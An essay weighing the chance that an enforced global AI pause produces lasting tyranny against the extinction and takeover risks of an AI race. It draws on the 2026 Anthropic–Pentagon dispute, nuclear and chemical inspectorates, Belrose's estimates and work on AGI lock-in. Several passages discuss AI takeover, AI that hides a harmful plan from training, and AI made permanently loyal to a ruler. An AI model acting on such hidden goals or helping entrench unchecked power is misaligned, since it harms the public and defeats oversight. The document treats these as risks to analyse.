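In March, before the export controls, Dwarkesh Patel concluded from the Pentagon dispute that people worried about AI safety have been naive about regulation. He argues that phrases such as "catastrophic risk" and "threat to national security" are so vague that an ambitious leader could interpret them however he likes, and could treat a model as a threat because it refused to help with mass surveillance. Hegseth had to improvise with a procurement law and a Cold War production act. Patel expects a regulator designed to control AI to give a future authoritarian government a much better tool. He would rather ban particular destructive uses of AI.

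The June order to Anthropic made Patel's warning look more credible. His argument is weaker against rules that leave little to interpret. For example, the MIRI draft sets a numerical upper limit on training, and an official cannot easily claim that a model trained with a tenth of that amount has broken it. Other parts of the draft would worry Patel more, especially the power to restrict research and to change the limits in an emergency. Sanders and Casar's ban on traits that "could lead to" superintelligence would too.

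The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen complained, more crudely, that everyone who had favoured government control of AI was "now opposed to government control of AI". The podcast host Robert Wiblin (2026), who has argued for years for more oversight of frontier AI, answered that people can support oversight of how companies train AI without supporting every use of state power over those companies. He said someone can want the fire chief to have the power to close streets and still object when the chief closes them at random and demands bribes to let people through.

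Wiblin also doubted that the government was acting out of concern about AI's power. He argued that if it had been, it would have made rules for the whole industry and asked Congress for a law, instead of singling out one company over a contract. Palmer Luckey, who founded the military contractor Anduril, had objected that elected leaders, not company executives, should control the armed forces. Wiblin agreed that this might be a reason to end the contract, but he saw nothing democratic about crushing a company that declined the work.

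Wiblin is right about hypocrisy. Ball and Patel, who are both wary of AI regulation, joined a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, so the case did not divide people by how much government they wanted. But Wiblin does not answer Patel's point. People can safely let a fire chief close streets because a mayor can dismiss him and a court can jail him, and Patel asks whether anyone could do the same to a president using an AI regulator. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic won an injunction on 26 March, the day after Wiblin recorded his reply and said it had a good chance, but it lost under the other law six months later.

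### Did the race make the government want these powers?

Pause advocates can explain both events differently. Governments fight over AI because it is strategically valuable, and a race with China makes it more so. Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and the D.C. Circuit was reluctant to interfere with how the department obtained "vital AI technology" in wartime. If neither the US nor China were allowed to build stronger AI, each would have less to gain from bullying its own companies, and a president would find it harder to call a company's scruples a threat to the nation.

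This explanation has some merit, but a pause would have come too late for the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth and Amodei were arguing over models that the military had used since 2024. A pause would leave those models in place, and they would remain the best available if no better ones appeared, so governments would still want to control them. The explanation fits the June order less well, because Commerce was trying to stop a model from reaching the wrong people and did not ask to use it more itself. During a pause, governments would have the same reason to restrict any dangerous model that developers had already trained.

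The argument is stronger when applied to the future. Each new generation of AI gives a government more reason to insist on obedience, and an army that has handed more work to machines can tolerate fewer refusals. A pause could keep that pressure from growing.

### What international inspectors have done with their powers

In the American events, a national government acted on its own. An AI treaty would also have international inspectors, whose record is longer and rather different.

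Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency count nuclear material, fit seals and cameras, and take samples at sites that governments have declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while the agency was checking its declared sites. After inspectors uncovered the programme in 1991, member states drew up a stronger agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places, often at a day's notice. It binds only countries that accept it. Governments can also turn away individual inspectors, as Iran did in 2023 with several of the most experienced.

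The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects declared weapons sites and commercial chemical plants. Any member can demand a surprise inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but no member has done so in more than 25 years. The OPCW cannot arrest anyone, fine a company or decide who may buy chemicals. Its inspectors report to governments, which decide what to do.

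Powerful governments have abused international weapons inspections. In 1991 the United Nations created a commission, UNSCOM, to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and member governments lent it most of its experts. In 1999 the Washington Post reported, citing US government employees and documents, that American intelligence had used the commission's monitoring equipment to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without the commission's knowledge. Later that year the UN replaced UNSCOM with a body that employed its own staff.

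Inspectors in AI data centres would be near information worth more to a spy than Iraqi radio traffic, including the code of frontier models and possibly people's private messages. The UN's solution would be hard to combine with the MIRI draft, which relies on American and Chinese officials to check each other because neither side would trust anyone else. Those officials would have the most reason both to report cheating and to steal information.

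Governments can also put pressure on the head of an international agency. In 2002 the US campaigned to remove José Bustani, the Brazilian head of the OPCW, accusing him of mismanagement. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have complicated the case for war. Members voted him out by 48 to 7, with 43 abstaining. An international labour tribunal ruled the next year that his dismissal was unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not get his job back.

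In each case a strong state misused a weak institution. These cases offer some reassurance that an inspectorate would not become a world government, but very little that the US or China would not use one for its own ends.

### Did the powers spread?

The powers of the nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors have grown within their own fields, but neither body has moved on to policing other technologies. The nuclear agency gained access to undeclared sites, and in 2018 OPCW members voted to let the organization name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Countries could not agree on similar inspections for biological weapons, because the US rejected the draft agreement in 2001 after years of negotiation.

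Governments can apply national laws that enforce treaties to conduct far removed from a treaty's purpose. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, spread irritating chemicals on a friend's car door, letterbox and front doorknob after discovering that the friend had been having an affair with her husband. The friend burned her thumb slightly. In a case that involved no international inspectors, federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law Congress had passed to carry out the chemical weapons treaty, and she received a six-year sentence. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2014.

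In this case, as in Anthropic's, American officials took a law written for hostile states or terrorists and applied it to a domestic target it was hardly meant to cover. An AI treaty would need similar laws in every member country, and national officials would apply them. The treaty's danger to citizens would probably come mostly from their own governments, so domestic courts and precise legal definitions would protect them more than the design of the international body would.

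The older nuclear and chemical inspectorates are a weaker guide to how much power an AI body would have, since far fewer businesses need uranium or nerve agents than AI chips. An AI treaty might also end with an authorised project to build advanced AI, whereas the nuclear agency does not build bombs. Both inspectorates stayed within their limits for decades, but two cases are too few to show that a body overseeing something much more valuable would do the same.

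The American cases also don't show how much danger a treaty would add, because the government did all this without one. If a president can already make a company withdraw a model by secret letter, a treaty law with published limits and a right of appeal might protect companies better than they are protected now. Patel could reply that governments usually add new powers to old ones rather than replacing them. To prevent this, Congress would have to narrow the export-control and procurement powers in the same law that created the treaty's enforcers. Sponsors of a ban could promise this without giving up much of their main aim, though a president would be reluctant to sign such a law.

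## Comparing the two risks: likelihood, permanence and severity

Many people who want a pause fear extinction at least as much as tyranny. Comparing R and T, the chances that racing and a treaty end in lasting unchecked rule, therefore leaves out a large part of their case. It also doesn't account for differences in how bad tyrannies are and how long they last.

### A formula for both disasters

Let X be the chance that humanity goes extinct or loses control to AI, and let T now be the chance of lasting tyranny by humans. Each depends on the policy in brackets, so T(race) is what R stood for and T(pause) is the old T. Let w be the badness of lasting tyranny relative to extinction. If w is 1 they are equally bad, and if w is 0.5 tyranny is half as bad. Assuming that the two disasters exclude each other and that nothing else matters, a pause is better when:

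X(race) + w × T(race) > X(pause) + w × T(pause)

The same condition, rearranged to show how dangerous to freedom racing has to be, is:

T(race) > T(pause) − [X(race) − X(pause)] ÷ w

The more a pause reduces the risk of extinction, the less racing has to threaten freedom for the pause to be worthwhile. A commenter in a discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* quotes Nick Bostrom, who similarly thought the case for surveillance and global governance was roughly proportional to the probability that they were needed to prevent a catastrophe.

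The formula leaves out some harms. People may die waiting for medicines that faster AI progress would have produced, and a scientist who can't publish an idea has lost some freedom even if no dictatorship follows.

### What Belrose's numbers imply

Nora Belrose is one of the few critics to have estimated both risks. She gave her estimates on 21 September 2023 in the comments below her essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023), which had presented only the argument. She put the chance of tyranny at "ballpark 30-40%" if a global pause were actually enforced, and the existential risk from a technical failure to align AI at 1% to 2%. She concluded that the risk of tyranny was the most important consideration in judging an enforced pause.

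If we take the middle of each range and assume that w is 1 and that a pause would completely remove the risk of extinction, the pause is better only if T(race) is above 35% − 1.5% = 33.5%. If X(race) is 20% instead, T(race) only has to be above 15%.

Belrose compared the tyranny a pause might cause with the AI disaster a race might cause, but she gave no figure for T(race), the risk that a race leads to tyranny. Pause advocates point to this risk when they are accused of authoritarianism. If T(race) is zero, her conclusion follows easily. If it is 40%, racing carries a combined risk of 41.5% and pausing carries 35%, so the pause is less risky by her own figures.

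Her reasons for optimism about alignment also make it hard to set T(race) near zero. She argued that developers can inspect and alter everything inside an AI, and that training would probably remove a secret plan to harm people because such a plan doesn't help the AI earn good ratings. Some readers objected that training might only teach an AI to behave nicely without changing its goals. But if Belrose is right, a would-be dictator could use the same methods to make an AI loyal to him.

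The table shows how high T(race) must be under different assumptions, keeping T(pause) at 35% and X(pause) at zero.

| X(race) | If w = 0.5 | If w = 1 | If w = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5% | 32% | 33.5% | 34.25% |
| 10% | 15% | 25% | 30% |
| 20% | Pause always better | 15% | 25% |
| 50% | Pause always better | Pause always better | 10% |

How bad tyranny is relative to extinction matters a lot to the comparison for someone who puts X(race) at 20%, but hardly at all for someone who shares Belrose's view of alignment, because on that view almost all the risk is tyranny under either a race or a treaty.

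Informed people's estimates of X(race) span most of the table. In *We're Not Ready*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if developers built advanced AI soon and kept roughly to their existing approach. At 10%, when w is 1, T(race) has to be above 25% for the pause to be better. At 90%, the pause is better even if racing never leads to tyranny.

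Setting X(pause) to zero favors the pause. Belrose expected a pause to raise the risk of a sudden and dangerous jump in ability, because developers would have much better chips when it ended. If X(pause) is instead 3%, which is double her midpoint for the alignment risk, T(race) has to be above 36.5%.

Belrose's 35% estimate is also open to question. David Manheim, the pause supporter she was arguing with, asked what kind of enforcement she had in mind, because a new world body with its own military is very different from an ordinary treaty with inspectors from several countries. Belrose answered that her estimate allowed for an ordinary treaty, but that she thought a pause would very likely need global governance, which she saw as the source of most of the risk.

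Her answer means the 35% is an average over two different kinds of pause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an enforced pause has an 80% chance of needing a world government, which brings a 43% risk of tyranny, and a 20% chance of needing only an ordinary treaty, which brings a 3% risk. The average is 0.8 × 43% + 0.2 × 3% = 35%. If the chance of needing a world government is only 20%, the average falls to 11%. Proposals such as the MIRI draft and Plan A don't create a world government, which is a reason to use a figure below Belrose's. However, the MIRI draft would still allow force against countries that refuse to comply.

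All these inputs are judgements, because nobody has observed a superintelligence or an enforced global pause, and the risks can't be calculated from past cases. The numbers are still useful because they show where two people disagree, and because describing both extinction and tyranny as "serious" isn't enough to choose between policies.

### How AI could make a regime permanent

Dictatorships have ended when rulers died, successors wanted something different, soldiers stopped obeying, or another country defeated them. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any mental work a human can, could remove all of these threats. Lock-in means that a state of affairs becomes practically impossible to reverse.

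A ruler can write a constitution, but later officials will reinterpret it. An AI that understood what he wanted could apply his wishes to situations he never thought of. Because the AI is software, the regime could keep exact copies in many places, compare them regularly and restore any that had changed. Future officials could consult an unaltered copy whenever they disagreed about what the ruler had meant. AI workers and soldiers built to share his aims would have no reason to rebel.

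Keeping many copies protects values very effectively from random damage. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of corruption in a given year, independently of the others, and the regime follows the majority and repairs the rest. With three copies, the chance that corruption reaches a majority in a year is about one in 3,400. With eleven, it is about one in two billion. Extra copies don't help if they all share a fault from the start, such as a misunderstanding that shows up only in unfamiliar circumstances.

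Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that institutions built this way could pursue their original aims for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. But they assume an institution with unchallenged economic and military power, and they mainly claim that lock-in would be technically feasible, which is little guide to how likely it is. Lock-in would also require AI that can be reliably aligned, so the danger of a permanent dictatorship is greatest if alignment goes well.

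The philosopher William MacAskill sees lock-in as a serious possibility within a lifetime. *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, which summarises his paper *Persistent Path-Dependence* (both published by Forethought), lists AGI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power and the first immortal beings among the mechanisms. In the paper, he expects events this century to settle about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future will be, mostly through things other than extinction or AI takeover, though he isn't confident the events will happen.

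Karnofsky is also tentative about lock-in. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on his blog Cold Takes, he named it as one of the weakest parts of his argument that this century could be the most important ever, and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Riedel's informal notes were among the few sources he could point to. The 2022 work is much more detailed, and makes a very long-lasting dictatorship look possible. That is enough to take T(race) seriously but not enough to estimate it.

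### Caplan's fear of world government

The economist Bryan Caplan argued that politics could make a tyranny last even without AGI ("The Totalitarian Threat," in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008).

Caplan noticed that popular revolt rarely brought down totalitarian rule. A world war removed Hitler, while Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Stalin's and Mao's systems were very secure when they were starving millions of people and became less so when conditions improved. The systems changed when new leaders took over. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping let farming become largely private, and Gorbachev began reforms that he lost control of.

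He thought these successors lost faith largely because they could see that freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can cut itself off from such comparisons, as North Korea has, but then it falls behind and may eventually become easy to conquer. Officials of a totalitarian world government would have no freer country to envy, and the government could stagnate for centuries without a rival overtaking it.

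Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and then last for at least 1,000 more. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25% if that number falls to one. He feared that "overblown doomsday worries" would become the excuse for uniting the world, and described how a powerful global environmental agency could end up running much of its members' domestic policy. A treaty enforcement body that controlled everyone's AI chips could expand in a similar way.

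This is a strong argument against enforcing a pause through a world government. It is much weaker against a treaty that leaves about 190 countries independent, because their people and officials could still compare their own government with others. A US president who misused a Department of Artificial Intelligence would be a danger mainly to Americans, who could still compare their government with Canada's.

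A race could also reduce the number of independent countries if the winner conquered or dominated the rest. Bostrom suggested this in a 2006 paper. Caplan replied in a footnote that modern communications made it highly implausible that the first country with an AI breakthrough could keep its monopoly long enough to reorganise world politics. The gap of about four months between the best closed and open models supports him so far. That gap would be less reassuring if AI began improving itself so quickly that four months was enough to win a war.

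Caplan accepted that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is really doomed without decisive action, but he didn't believe it was. After reading the whole book, he wrote on Econlib (2008) that only nuclear war gave him pause, and that it wasn't clear any of the other risks, including AI, threatened his readers' lives more than air travel. In the formula, he put X(race) close to zero. Readers who think AI has become more dangerous since 2008 can accept everything he says about succession and still reach a different conclusion.

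### How long a tyranny could last without advanced AI

A tyrant who came to power through a pause and kept it in force would not have the AI that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe. He would grow old, and he would need human officials, some of whom would privately disagree with him and one of whom would eventually succeed him. Caplan doubted that better surveillance would solve this problem, because the people who end such regimes are secret sceptics near the top of the party. He worried more about technologies that could screen out those sceptics or keep the ruler alive indefinitely.

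How long a regime lasts depends heavily on succession. To use invented numbers, suppose a new ruler takes over every 25 years and each has a 20% chance of dismantling the regime. The regime then has a 41% chance of surviving for a century and about a 1% chance of surviving for five. If it instead rules the whole world, and each leader has only a 2% chance of ending it because they never see a better system, its chance of lasting five centuries is 67%. Without advanced AI, a tyranny in one country would probably end within a few generations, while a world government could last for a very long time.

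Treating the two kinds of tyranny as equally bad may therefore be a mistake. Suppose a permanent AI-backed dictatorship is as bad as extinction, but a tyranny created by a pause is half as bad because people eventually escape from it. With Belrose's figures, the pause is better if T(race) is above 0.5 × 35% − 1.5% = 16%, about half the original threshold. If the tyranny created by a pause is a fifth as bad, the threshold is 5.5%. Belrose wrote of permanent tyranny in her essay but only of "tyranny" in the comment with the estimate, so it isn't clear how much of her 30% to 40% refers to permanent tyranny.

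The weak point is the assumption that the tyrant would keep the pause in force. A dictator who controlled the world's AI chips could secretly start building superintelligence, or announce that it was now safe and give himself the only licence. He would have good reason to want an adviser that never died and guards that never refused an order. He might hold back for fear of losing control of the superintelligence, as a cautious democracy would, but that is weak protection. He would also have the AI that existed when the pause began, which might already help him find disloyal officials. A tyranny under a pause is likely to be temporary only if an outsider, such as a rival government with inspectors in its data centres, can stop it from breaking its own ban.

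### If a pause only postpones the race

A temporary pause may only delay the race. If the race resumes when the pause ends, people face all of its risks in addition to the danger of the pause itself. The formula leaves this out because it treats a pause as a permanent alternative to the race.

Suppose T(race) and X(race) are both 20%, w is 1, and a ten-year pause carries a 5% risk of tyranny. If the race after the pause is as risky as racing now, the combined risk with the pause is 5% + 0.95 × 40% = 43%, slightly worse than the 40% from racing now. The pause becomes worthwhile if the combined risk of the later race is below about 37%. If the pause itself carries Belrose's 35% risk of tyranny, the later risk has to fall below 8%, which would take extraordinary progress.

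How much progress a pause would bring is also a matter of judgement. In a 2026 discussion on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, one reader guessed that nearly half the risk of an unregulated race comes from foolish mistakes that companies make in a hurry. Hanson had written that there was little reason to think anyone was close to dramatic gains in controlling AI. A pause with a 5% risk of its own is clearly worthwhile if the reader is right and the pause prevents those mistakes, but it may achieve very little if Hanson is right.

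Technical progress alone could also make the danger to freedom worse. In the same example, X(race) of 20% leaves an 80% chance that humans stay in control of AI, so T(race) of 20% means that one in four of those cases ends in tyranny. If researchers used the pause to solve alignment completely but governments did nothing about coups, X would fall to zero and humans would always stay in control, but one in four cases would still end in tyranny. Including the pause's own 5%, the combined risk would fall from 40% to about 29%, but the risk of tyranny would rise from 20% to that same 29%. Anyone who weighs the two disasters equally would consider this pause a success, but it would have failed to protect freedom. To lower T(race), governments would also have to spend the time on safeguards against coups.

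A longer pause doesn't avoid the problem, because its own risk builds up. *The Time of Perils* (2025), a working paper on extinction risk, illustrates this with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If that risk stayed the same in every century, the total would reach 84% over 1,000 years. Similarly, if an enforcing body had a 1% chance each year of turning into a tyranny, the total risk would be about 10% after ten years and reach Belrose's 35% after 43. The annual risk might fall as courts and legislatures learned to control the body, or rise as cheaper training forced it to watch more people. Barnett argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that a temporary halt could easily become a lasting one, so an advocate of a ten-year pause can't safely count only the first ten years of risk.

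If a dictatorship is going to come anyway, delaying it by ten years still has some value for the people who live in freedom during that time. But preventing it would be worth much more, and advocates who speak of permanent tyranny are claiming to prevent it.

### Could permanent tyranny be worse than extinction?

Some people would set w above 1. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that a perpetual dystopia could be as bad as extinction or possibly worse. Caplan thought the same might be true of an eternity of totalitarianism, and quoted the torturer in George Orwell's *1984*, who promises a world with no emotions except "fear, rage, triumph and self-abasement". Extinction would end all suffering as well as all happiness, whereas a cruel regime could keep causing suffering for millions of years.

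Most dictatorships, though, are nothing like the one in *1984*. People under them fall in love, raise children and usually want to go on living. Caplan himself thought technology might make a future totalitarian state less violent, since a regime that could make its subjects docile wouldn't need to terrorise them. Life under such a regime may be horrible, but it isn't obviously worse than everyone being dead.

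The value of w is an average over all these regimes, so the worst ones can account for most of it even if they are rare. Suppose that nine out of ten lasting tyrannies are 0.3 times as bad as extinction and the tenth is five times as bad. The average is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.77, and nearly two-thirds of it comes from the tenth. Preventing sadistic people from getting power could therefore do more good than slightly reducing the overall chance of dictatorship.

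How bad X would be is also a matter of judgement. Hanson told a reader on his blog that he sees a low chance of AI killing everyone soon, and that he places "high value" on a successful AI civilisation even if it has no humans in it. Most people would find little consolation in that. Someone who agreed with Hanson would use a smaller penalty for X in the formula, which has the same effect as a larger w. If an AI takeover were only a quarter as bad as permanent tyranny, w would be 4. With X(race) at 20% and T(pause) at 35%, the pause would then be the better choice only if T(race) were above 30%.

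A high w doesn't favour either side by itself. The hardware adviser who opposed strict chip controls warned that they could lead to a future worse than no future, and pause advocates can say the same about a race. As w gets very large, the risk of extinction becomes negligible in the formula, leaving only the comparison between T(race) and T(pause).

But the argument for a very high w depends on the tyranny lasting more or less forever, and the best account of how it could last that long relies on advanced AI. Anyone who finds both ideas convincing should worry most about whoever controls that AI, whether a company that won the race or an enforcing body that broke its own ban. A pause that kept everyone, including the enforcers, from having advanced AI might still lead to tyranny, but the tyranny probably wouldn't be permanent unless it covered the whole world.
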